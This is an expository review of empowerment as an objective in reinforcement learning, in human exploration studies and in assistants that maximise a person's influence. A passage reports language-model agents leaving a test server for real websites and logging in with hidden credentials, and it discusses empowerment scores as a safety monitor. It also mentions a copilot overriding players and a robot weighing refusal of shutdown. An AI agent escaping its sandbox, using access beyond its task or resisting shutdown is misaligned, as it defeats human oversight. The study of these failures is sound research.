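where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. An agent maximising this score is simply trying to get close to its target, which is ordinary goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. The usual way of training an agent to reach given goals therefore also maximises a bound on mutual information. The bound is loose because the decoder never adapts, but training is stable because the reward never changes.

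Choi and colleagues also let the decoder learn a separate $\sigma$ for each direction. They tested this on a point moving in two dimensions, with random forces disturbing its motion in one of them. The learned values were 0.368 for the undisturbed direction and 1.648 for the disturbed one, so the agent concentrated on the part of its position that it could control. This is sensible for measuring influence, but less useful to anyone whose goal lies along the disturbed direction.

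When the decoder learns freely, the labels are arbitrary, so two skills can swap destinations without changing the score. This is harmless while the labels belong to the agent, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, but it becomes a problem when the labels stand for a person's goals.

### What the learned skills leave out

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that learning skills that maximise $I(S; Z)$ does not prepare an agent for every task, however many skills it learns. The paper describes each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later time discounted.

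Suppose an agent has three buttons, A, B and C, and each sends it to one of three rooms with fixed probabilities, regardless of where it is now. If each button is treated as a skill, maximising the mutual information between skills and rooms favours skills whose room probabilities are far from the average across all the skills in use. The best mixture uses A and B half the time each, which gives average probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for the three rooms.

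| Policy | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Divergence from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.447 bits |
| Always press B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.447 bits |
| Always press C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.064 bits |

Button C gets zero probability because its results are too similar to the average. If a reward later appears in room 3, an agent using the learned skills spends only 10% of its time there, while pressing C would have raised that to 20%.

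The general proof compares the number of distinct skills that can be learned with the number of corners in the set of achievable state distributions. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one optimal policy is at a corner, and every corner is optimal for some reward. The learned skills are all at corners, but they must also be equally far from the average distribution. Unless an unusual number of corners are at exactly the same distance, there can be no more distinct skills than states. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, that is up to 1,048,576 corners and at most ten distinct skills. Adding skill labels beyond that limit only produces duplicates.

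More favourably, the same paper shows that the average of the skills is the best starting point for an agent that will face the worst possible reward and is penalised for moving away from where it started, with the penalty measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, no policy is more than 0.447 bits from the average, and any other starting point would be further than that from A or B. However, the proof assumes that the agent can adjust its distribution over states directly. A real agent can only change its behaviour and see which states result, and Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation idealised.

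### Comparing predictions with and without the action

Another way to estimate influence is to measure how much knowing the action improves predictions. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) trained one network to predict the next observation from the current one, and a second that also received the action. The agent earned extra reward where the second network predicted better. Under several assumptions, this reward tracks the mutual information between action and observation for the agent's current behaviour, which cannot exceed its empowerment.

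Each agent had ten training runs per task in grid worlds where the only outside reward came at the end. In a task with three rooms, the influence-seeking agent took 0.67 million frames on average to succeed, compared with 6.7 million for a standard learner (counting failed runs as ten million) and 0.33 million for an agent rewarded for novelty. The influence-seeking agent was the fastest in a task with a locked door off a corridor, and there was no significant difference in a third task. Seeking influence can help an agent explore, but these results don't show that it is generally better than seeking novelty.

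Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use a similar comparison to evaluate agents built on language models. They hoped to assess general ability without writing a large set of tasks and scoring rules. Their quantity, "effective empowerment", is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(A_t; S_+ \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $S_+$ is the state a random number of steps later. The calculation uses the agent's own action frequencies, so the result is not a capacity. An agent that always took the same action in a given state would score zero, however well it chose. Song and colleagues give the agents varied goals to produce varied behaviour, although the estimator never sees those goals.

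States are hard to count in text because different descriptions, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", can refer to the same situation. EELMA converts each text into a list of numbers so that similar descriptions end up close together. A network then learns to identify which observation actually followed, when the alternatives come from other runs. It does this once with the action as input and once without it, and the difference between the two scores is the estimate of empowerment. Each score comes from a lower bound, but their difference is not a bound and can be negative.

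In small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values were known, the rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.94. When the researchers reworded the observations, simple counting had typical errors of 0.302 bits on the grid and 0.438 on the puzzle, compared with 0.048 and 0.127 for EELMA. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered the agents' scores from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 on the puzzle. In harder versions, with more boxes or disks, the agents achieved a smaller share of the theoretical capacity and earned lower task rewards.

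The results were less consistent in realistic settings. On WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, Song and colleagues compared agents based on older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5). Effective empowerment and task reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three types of website but no clear relation on a fourth, a shopping site whose tasks also required reasoning about prices. Pooling the results lowered the correlation to 0.39, but measures that only counted varied behaviour did worse, at 0.16 or below.

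High empowerment scores sometimes came from influence that had nothing to do with the task. In 40% of its runs on a copy of Reddit, the Qwen agent left the test server for real websites, which raised its score. In a simulation of a shop's customer service, agents passed only 3–7% of tasks, and smaller models scored higher than larger ones because their invalid requests produced many different error messages. In an airline version with pass rates of 28–34%, larger models scored higher, as expected.

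These failures count against effective empowerment as a measure of competence, but detecting some of them, such as an agent leaving its test server, would be useful for safety monitoring. Song and colleagues tested this use by removing the automatic login from a shop's administration site and placing the credentials on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one earlier step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The difference was significant for passwords but not for usernames alone. They suggest that these scores could show when an agent gains access to something, without anyone listing the dangerous actions beforehand. One staged login is limited evidence for this, and the false signals from error messages would also be a problem for a monitor.

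### Groups whose members each seek empowerment

When several agents share a world, each one's influence depends on what the others do. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the other agents' actions as interference, like several radio transmitters broadcasting at once. In the simplest case, where one action affects one sensor reading, an agent's empowerment is

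$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise} + \text{interference}}\right),$$

where the signal is the strength of the agent's own effect on the reading. With a signal of 3 and noise of 1, the agent has 1 bit. Interference of 2 from a neighbour halves this to 0.5 bits.

The general method approximates each agent's effects as linear and limits how strongly the agent can act. Each agent in turn finds its best probing distribution given the others', and the calculation repeats until no agent can gain by changing its distribution. Each agent then moves towards states where its own empowerment is higher.

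Shah and colleagues first simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent could turn its own pendulum and sense only its angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to hold itself upright while the tendon restrained the weaker one. Agents of similar strength could both stand upright, though each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand agent could stand upright at strengths that had previously been too low.

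They also simulated a flock of 125 agents with a built-in rule to align with their neighbours. Under that rule alone, the flock soon moved in a single direction and average empowerment fell. When each agent also sought control over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

No one programmed the two streams, but they depend on what the researchers chose to measure. Shah and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to keep as many different future views as possible and formed a cohesive flock with a shared direction. Both objectives reward keeping options open, so knowing only that about an objective is not enough to predict how a group will behave.

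In a final simulation, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of one leader, which maximised its own. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the rest of the flock, while the other 99 aligned with one another and gave up their freedom of direction.

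## Do people seek empowerment?

Cognitive scientists use empowerment as a hypothesis about motivation. People explore and children play with objects even without a reward, and they learn what causes what by doing so. A desire for influence over events might explain this behavior. Artificial agents seek influence because a programmer rewards them for it, but whether people seek it is an empirical question, and there are competing explanations for why they explore and play.

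Suppose a child keeps pressing the keys of a toy piano. She may like sounds she hasn't heard before (novelty), she may be finding out how the piano works (information gain), or she may enjoy the music (expected reward). If she is seeking empowerment, she likes the piano because different keys reliably make different sounds, and it will still appeal to her once she knows them all. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) similarly contrasts empowerment with motives for learning, since empowerment gives a reason to act even when there is nothing new to learn. However, computing empowerment requires a model of the world, so empowerment doesn't explain why anyone would explore to build one. Salge and colleagues only hypothesised that it could explain this if the agent also modelled how exploring would change what it knows.

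### A game of combining elements

The largest study of people is by Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*. They analysed 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, an online game that offers no outside reward. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. For example, fire and earth make lava, which players can use in later combinations. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 (about 1.3%) of the 259,560 possible combinations work.

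The researchers scored each element $e$ by the number $N(e)$ of distinct elements it can produce when combined with anything else in the game. "Human" leads to 83 elements and "alien" to one. The value of trying a combination $c$ is then

$$V(c) = p(\text{success} \mid c) \sum_e p(e \mid c)\, N(e).$$

Players don't know the game's rules, so neural networks estimated the probabilities from the meanings of the elements' names and from part of the rules.

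Brändle and colleagues call this value empowerment, but it is not a channel capacity. $N(e)$ is a count instead of a logarithm, and it includes combinations with elements the player doesn't yet have.

The main rival model favoured elements that the player had rarely used:

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_e + 1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts so far and $n_e$ the number that used element $e$. The researchers compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen. Both models helped to predict the choices, with regression coefficients of 0.38 for $V$ and 0.22 for uncertainty, although the method could not fully distinguish uncertainty-guided choices from random ones. Players also strongly preferred elements they had just used, partly because the interface left these on the screen. Allowing for this habit left the coefficient for $V$ at 0.40.

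Players may simply want a combination to work, and this explanation is harder to rule out. A failed combination produces nothing, so successful ones tend to have higher $V$. When the researchers compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, the coefficient was 0.08. This is not directly comparable with 0.38, because the test used the game's true rules, which players could only guess at. A separate analysis that controlled for the predicted chance of success gave 0.12. With more than four million choices, even small effects are easy to detect. These results suggest that players considered what an element could lead to but also cared a good deal about making something new.

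Brändle and colleagues also paid 97 people to play a smaller version of the game and 98 to play one with the same rules but scrambled pictures and nonsense names. The coefficient for $V$ was 0.30 in the meaningful version and −0.05 in the scrambled one. Apparently, people need some idea of where an action might lead before they can seek options. But the comparison doesn't show whether they want options or successes, because both are harder to predict in the scrambled version.

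### Children, adults and agents in an open world

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, studied 26 children, with an average age of 9.4, and 24 adults. The participants played Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials and build tools, for up to 20 minutes. Nobody told them what to aim for. The researchers measured each player's empowerment as

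$$\sum_s \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s),$$

where $S'$ is the state after one action. Each term is a one-step channel capacity, but the researchers estimated it from what happened to that particular player and treated untried actions as having random results. The sum therefore measures how much control a player has discovered across the whole session, whereas the 2005 definition scores a single situation.

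Players who unlocked more of the game's achievements scored higher on this measure of empowerment and on the variety of states they visited. Information gain showed no such relation. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may matter more early in exploration and empowerment more later. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes the relation between curiosity and empowerment as a feedback loop. Curiosity dominates while uncertainty is high, but new abilities, such as a child's learning to walk, also give a person more to be curious about.

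The correlation with achievements is weak evidence about motives. Making a pickaxe puts a player in new situations where new actions work, so a successful player's total empowerment will tend to rise whatever the player wanted. The estimate can also count luck as control. If a player tries two actions once each and happens to get different results, the method assigns at least one bit of empowerment. Information gain's poor performance may have a similar technical cause, since the measure rises when a player tries many actions that do nothing.

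The same study included a smaller analysis of ten children who talked to themselves enough for their remarks to be analysed. Those who stated goals in a larger share of their remarks also reached more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8. Lidayan and colleagues call this exploratory, and ten children are too few to establish much. Still, it suggests that people exploring freely often have a particular goal in mind.

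The study also trained artificial agents to seek variety, information or a reward tailored to the game, but none to seek empowerment, so it could not test the suggestion that empowerment would make a better training signal. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, which compared 24 objectives, including empowerment and methods that learn distinguishable skills. They let agents explore without a task, then tested how well the resulting world models supported tasks. In a version of Crafter played from images, curiosity worked best, and many of the skill-based methods were no more useful than random exploration. Keller and colleagues suspect that part of the difficulty is estimating mutual information from images. Because they tested only what helps machines learn with current methods, their result doesn't show what motivates people.

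### Learning what causes what

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik connects empowerment with how children learn about causes. Many cognitive scientists describe this learning as inference, in which a child sees a pattern of events and works out which causal structure probably produced it. But the child has a great many possible structures to consider. In *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain*, Gopnik (2024) proposes that empowerment links this account to reinforcement learning: a child who looks for actions that reliably make a difference will discover causes, and knowing causes will give the child more control.

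The abstract of a talk by Gopnik (UC Irvine, 2024) describes an agent that gets a reward when varying its action systematically varies the outcome. This reward is mutual information rather than capacity, so a baby who kicked all the time would get no reward, even if every kick moved a toy.

Infants vary their actions. In the 1970s Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, and babies as young as three months learned to kick to make it move. In more recent work, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, which reveals the effect of a kick but gives them less movement to watch. In related experiments, babies kept turning their heads to switch on lights that they barely glanced at. Neither behaviour would make much sense if they only wanted to enjoy the display.

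Toddlers also seem to learn causes more readily from actions than from events. When two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block and a light come on, they copied the action to get the light. When the car moved by itself, they looked towards the light, so they had noticed the connection, but they did not try to make it come on.

Gopnik's group later tested 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults with three pretend star-making machines. The first always made stars of the same size, the second made a small, medium or large star depending on which slot the person used, and the third made the three sizes at random. Only the second gives the person control over size, with a capacity of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, while the other two have zero capacity. The experiment can therefore distinguish a preference for control from a preference for variety or predictability.

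When the task was to make an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the correct slot on the controllable machine, compared with 33% expected by chance. Many participants therefore recognised control when they needed it, but the task itself gave them a reason to use that machine. Their choice of which machine to keep for play is a better test of whether they wanted control for its own sake. The controllable machine was chosen by 59% of adults, while the children divided about evenly among the three machines. Both groups were more interested in the random machine for play than for work. In this experiment, surprise may have appealed to children during play as much as control did.

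Gopnik's account also needs to allow for causal knowledge that brings no control. Someone can learn why the tides rise without gaining any control over them, or learn that a switch they thought worked is connected to nothing. A learner who sought only influence would have little reason to study either, unless they hoped to use the knowledge. *Empowerment and Causal Learning*, a workshop paper on the same idea, presents the connection between causal knowledge and control as a hypothesis.

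### Control over one's own understanding

People also have to decide how much detail to notice. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, propose that they choose the level of detail that gives them the most control over their own future understanding. The measure they test, a form of "representational empowerment", is

$$\max_{p(u)} I(U; \Gamma(Z) \mid z).$$

Here $U$ is a sequence of changes to a person's mental model, $z$ is the model they start with and $Z$ the one they end with. $\Gamma(Z)$ lists which of a set of goals they could achieve by planning with the new model. The formula is the capacity of the channel from changes in the model to attainable goals.

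Seventy participants tried to discover hidden rules linking the temperature, colour and weight of several flasks. At each step they chose what to alter and whether to see the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer readings were noisier. Participants chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%. Ordinary empowerment best predicted what they altered, and the new measure best predicted the level of detail they chose. Information gain was a worse predictor of both. People who used medium detail more often also achieved more goals, but the correlation was only 0.24.

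In simulations, Dai and colleagues could assign the learners' motives directly. They scored each learner from 0 to 1 on how well it recovered the hidden rules.

| How the learner chose the level of detail | How it chose what to alter | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Representational empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.703 |
| Representational empowerment | At random | 0.507 |
| At random | Ordinary empowerment | 0.376 |
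| Ordinary empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.120 |

Ordinary empowerment was useful for choosing actions but harmful for choosing how much detail to observe, because it always favoured the finest readings, which have more values to tell apart. The measure that worked for choosing the level of detail ignores distinctions that don't affect any goal. This is some evidence that goals shape how people explore, though the experiment gave participants explicit goals to reach at the end of each task.

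### From wanting control to benefiting from it

Even if people seek control, having more of it may not be good for them. They may want it only as a means to other things. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) tested for this in *The Control Premium* by having participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given what participants believed about each person's chances, they would have earned most by betting on themselves in 56.4% of decisions. They bet on themselves in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up 8–15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

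The preference for control also depends on cost and confidence. Participants bet on their partner in about a third of decisions. The most common premium was zero, though more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred to avoid control. The choice was between having some influence over a payment and having none, so the results don't show that people with twenty options would pay for a twenty-first. Too many options can be a burden.

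People can also enjoy an activity that gives them very little control. In *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022) propose that flow, the experience of being absorbed in what one is doing, increases with $I(M; E)$, the mutual information between a step towards a goal, $M$, and the outcome, $E$. Their participants tried to hit a tile by pressing a key before it disappeared, and a hit changed their chance of a small cash prize. In the table below, the chance of a prize after a miss is 1 minus the chance after a hit.

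| Chance of a hit | Chance of a prize after a hit | Overall chance of a prize | $I(M; E)$ | Capacity from $M$ to $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 74% | 0.358 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.029 bits | 0.029 bits |

The first two games have the same capacity, and players succeed more often in the second, but the theory predicts more flow in the first because the outcome is less certain beforehand. In two experiments with 365 and 249 participants, reported flow did increase with $I(M; E)$. But the program largely determined whether participants hit the tile. On some trials the tile disappeared after a quarter of a second, too fast for almost anyone, and on the others it stayed long enough to make a hit easy. Participants felt that they had been slightly too slow or just in time.

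Melnikoff and colleagues use the same theory to explain the appeal of slot machines. The symbols on the reels remove all uncertainty about the payout, so $I(M; E)$ is high even though the player cannot influence which symbols appear. A gambler's absorption is therefore poor evidence that the machine gives them control, or that playing is good for them. A follow-up, *Optimal Task Representations for Engagement, Enjoyment, and Performance*, reports three experiments supporting the idea that how people think about a task affects how much they enjoy it. If so, their enjoyment can change while their actual options stay the same.

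Organisational researchers measure "psychological empowerment" by asking employees how competent and influential they feel at work. The answers can matter for morale, but they measure beliefs rather than actual authority. A manager could raise the scores through praise without giving employees any more say in decisions, and employees may not realise how much authority they have.

People don't always value feeling powerful, either. In *I'm the Leader and I'm Going to Save the World*, Vornhagen, Bennett and colleagues (2023) asked 250 people about video games that had made them feel empowered or disempowered. Empowering experiences were often positive and disempowering ones often negative. But some players described victories that followed long periods of failure, and others valued losing power because of what it meant in the story. A measure that counted only what the player could bring about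 at each moment would record those episodes as losses.

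## What happens when an AI agent maximises a person's empowerment instead of its own?

Unlike an assistant in an assistance game, an assistant that raises a person's empowerment does not have to infer their goals. In an assistance game, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out in 2016, the person and the assistant share a reward function that only the person knows.

In a simple version, the assistant keeps a list of possible goals with a probability for each. When the person takes an action $a$, the assistant multiplies the probability of each goal $g$ by $p(a \mid g)$, the chance that someone with that goal would act this way, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a person is equally likely to want the kitchen or the garden, and 80% of people heading for the kitchen turn left, compared with 20% of those heading for the garden. If the person turns left, the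 probability that they want the kitchen rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

Inferring a person's goal from their movements can go wrong even when the arithmetic is right. If the kitchen and the bathroom are at the end of the same corridor, walking down it gives no evidence about which one the person wants. If they are looking for the cellar, and it isn't on the assistant's list of possible goals, the assistant can grow confident in a wrong answer. They may also change their mind on the way, or take wrong turns more often than the assistant's model allows.

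*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates maximising a person's empowerment with a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer their goal opens door B by mistake. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

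The objective also favours some kinds of help over others. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could clear a path or carry the person through. An empowerment-maximising robot would usually clear the path, because a person being carried has little influence over where they go.

A designer who builds an agent to maximise a person's empowerment still assumes that more influence will help with whatever that person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games, in which empowerment stands in for the person's unknown reward.

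### A replacement for Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must not injure a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect its own existence, in that order of priority. A real robot following these laws would have to understand what counts as harm or as an order. In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed replacing the laws with three empowerment heuristics, which a robot could compute from a model of how actions change the world.

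Human empowerment is meant to protect the person. An injured or trapped person can affect less of the world, so a robot that keeps their empowerment high would try to prevent a fall and would move a shelf that blocked the way out. Human-to-robot empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's later state, is meant to keep the robot responsive. It is 2 bits if four gestures reliably produce four different responses, and zero if the robot ignores the person. The robot's own empowerment serves self-preservation, since a robot with a flat battery cannot do anything.

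Responsiveness in this sense is weaker than obedience. A robot that turned left when told to turn right, and right when told to turn left, would score as well as an obedient one, just as swapping the wires left the drinks machine's capacity unchanged. The three quantities can also conflict, and without Asimov's ranking the designer has to decide how much each one counts. An order to switch off permanently is a hard case because obeying it reduces the robot's own empowerment to zero and leaves the person unable to command it again, while refusing it takes an option away from the person now.

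It also matters who influences whom. In 2016 Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton combined similar quantities to control companion characters in video games. According to Du and colleagues, that version included the companion's influence on the player, whereas the later proposal includes the person's influence on the robot. A companion could increase the earlier term by being able to get in the player's way.

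### Rewarding a variety of final positions

Du and colleagues trained assistants by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{original}}$ covers anything the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight of human empowerment.

Their first test used a simulated person on a small grid, trapped by blocks that only the assistant could move. The person headed straight for a goal that the assistant could not see. The researchers estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The table gives the results of 100 trials with the person in the centre of the grid and a block on each side. A trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

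| How the assistant chose its actions | Success rate | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every cell on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximised human empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knew the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the person's true goal. The person stopped beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, so neither made progress. An empowerment-maximising assistant would move that block because it restricts the person. But when the list of goals was short and correct, goal inference succeeded as often as empowerment maximisation and took about half as many steps. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

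Du and colleagues found empowerment too slow to compute when training with real people, so they used a proxy. The program simulates several runs of random actions from the current state and calculates the variance of the end positions. This is quick, but variance measures how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many there are. Suppose someone on a line can choose to end at 0 or at 10. If they pick each half the time, the variance is 25, though they have only 1 bit of empowerment. If they can choose any whole number from 0 to 10, they have log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits, but the variance under random choice is only 10. If the wind blows them to 0 or 10 with equal probability, the variance is again 25, though they have no influence over where they end. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes noise that is weak and about the same everywhere.

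Twenty people played Lunar Lander in a test of the proxy. In this game, the player steers a spacecraft onto a marked site. A copilot program could override the player's commands. It received the lander's motion and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the site. Each participant played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the empowerment bonus and 50 with one trained without it. Participants landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier (an average of 6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.55). They rated it higher for control over the lander too, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions.

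Both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the right site, so the experiment tested empowerment only as an addition to a task reward. The proxy did not separate the player's influence from the copilot's, since both controlled the same lander. The bonus made the lander slower and more stable, which gave players more time to steer. When the researchers set $c$ too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which keeps many positions within reach that landing would give up.

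### Preserving another agent's choices

An assistant may not have a simulator for trying out another agent's actions. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) therefore proposes three quantities that an assistant could estimate by watching the other agent, called the leader. "Discrete choice" is the number of states the leader might reach in $n$ steps under its current policy. "Entropic choice" is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, given the assistant's actions, so the assistant gains nothing by varying its own movements. "Immediate choice" is the entropy of the leader's next action.

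Entropic choice counts noise as well as influence:

$$H(S_n \mid s) = I(A^n; S_n \mid s) + H(S_n \mid A^n, s).$$

The last term is zero in a deterministic world. But on the panel whose broken wiring lights one of two lamps at random, entropic choice is 1 bit even though the person has no influence over which lamp lights.

Immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next move, can rise when the leader becomes more indecisive rather than more free. Suppose a leader has five possible moves, one leading to an apple worth 1 and the others worth nothing, and picks each move with a probability proportional to $e^{3 \times \text{value}}$. The entropy of its next move is then 0.98 bits. If the assistant blocks the way to the apple, all five moves are worth nothing and the entropy rises to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

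In one experiment the assistant did block the leader's way, though for a slightly different reason. An apple lay at the end of a narrow hallway. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the assistant stood in the entrance to keep the leader out, because the leader would have few moves available inside. With a longer horizon and the same discount factor, it stayed out of the way. Those settings also worked in a second task, where the assistant held down a switch to keep a door open for the leader. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried the method of Du and colleagues on both tasks with horizons from 1 to 12. It opened the door only at horizons 2 to 5 and left the hallway clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked for both.

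The larger tests used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. An assistant rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice became about as helpful as one that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three assistants rewarded for a fleeing agent's immediate choice protected it from its pursuers better than assistants trained on that agent's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because immediate choice gives feedback at every step, whereas captures are rare.

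The researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, so these tests did not show that an assistant can learn to help purely by watching. All the leaders were trained programs, and the one in the foraging game had learned to play with a cooperative partner, so it could already use help.

### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Du and colleagues' proxy uses random actions, most of which a real person would never take. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead measure influence under the person's actual behaviour. Their assistant maximises "effective empowerment", the quantity that Song and colleagues later used to evaluate language-model agents, added up over time:

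$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(A_{h,t}; S_+ \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $S_+$ is the state a random number of steps later. Because the sum includes future situations, the assistant can accept a temporary loss of human influence to bring the person somewhere with more of it.

The algorithm, ESR, repeats a cycle. The person and the assistant act together while the program records what happens. As in Song and colleagues' method, neural networks then learn to pick out the later state that actually followed, once with the person's action as input and once without it. The difference between the two scores gives, up to a constant,

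$$\log \frac{p(s_+ \mid s, a_r, a_h)}{p(s_+ \mid s, a_r)},$$

which is how much more likely the person's action made the later state. The assistant receives this difference as its reward, improves its policy by reinforcement learning, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a person presses the two buttons of the drinks machine equally often. The score is log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.848 bits when the tea button delivers tea, and log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.322 bits when it delivers coffee. The average score, weighted by how often each outcome happens, is 0.531 bits, which is the machine's capacity. But someone who always presses the tea button scores zero, so an assistant with this objective would gain nothing by repairing the machine for them.

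In the block-moving task with two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, played from images and with a program trained by imitation in place of the person. The table gives average rewards in three kitchens.

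| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In tests without real people, ESR scored 21–40% more than the random assistant. The other methods were weak comparisons, since AvE did worse than the random assistant in every kitchen and reward inference did worse in two.

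### Does effective empowerment guarantee reward?

Myers and colleagues also give a theorem that relates effective empowerment to how well the person does. It makes four assumptions:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational, a form of soft maximisation. They choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total discounted reward they can expect after it, given the assistant's policy. The number $\beta > 0$ sets how consistently they choose better actions.
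- Their reward function $R$ is random, and $(R + 1/|\mathcal{S}|)/(1-\gamma)$ has a uniform distribution over all the ways of dividing a total of 1 among the $|\mathcal{S}|$ states.
- For some pair of human and assistant policies, every state has a positive probability of occurring later (ergodicity).
- The discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

The theorem then states that

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J,$$

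where $e \approx 2.718$ and $J$ is the person's expected total reward, averaged over the possible reward functions and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In this version of effective empowerment, each term also takes account of all earlier states and human actions.

The inequality gives a lower bound on the person's reward. With $\beta = 5$, effective empowerment of 0.25 nats guarantees a reward of at least 0.27, and 0.36 nats guarantees at least 0.33. But the inequality would still allow the person's actual reward to fall, for example from 0.6 to 0.4, while their effective empowerment rose from 0.25 to 0.36 nats.

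The assumptions also don't fit much of ordinary life. Under the uniform distribution, a person is as likely to value standing in a particular corner as having enough to eat. The proof also takes a limit in which the distant future no longer depends on the present state. In that limit, an action gives information about the distant future only by revealing something about the person's reward function. This reasoning fails if one mistake can trap the person permanently, an outcome an assistant should help to prevent.

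The proof also has a gap. Myers and colleagues show that the information a person's actions carry about their reward function is at most $(\beta/e)^2$. They then multiply this limit by the square of an expected reward that is no greater than 1, which lowers the limit without justification. For example, suppose someone with $\beta = 1$ chooses once between two outcomes and is equally likely to want either. The one they want is worth 1 to them and the other 0. They choose the one they want 73% of the time, and their choice carries 0.111 nats about what they want. This is below the original limit of 0.135 but above the lowered limit of 0.072. A single choice is outside the theorem's long-horizon setting, so the example does not refute the theorem, but it shows that this step needs another argument.

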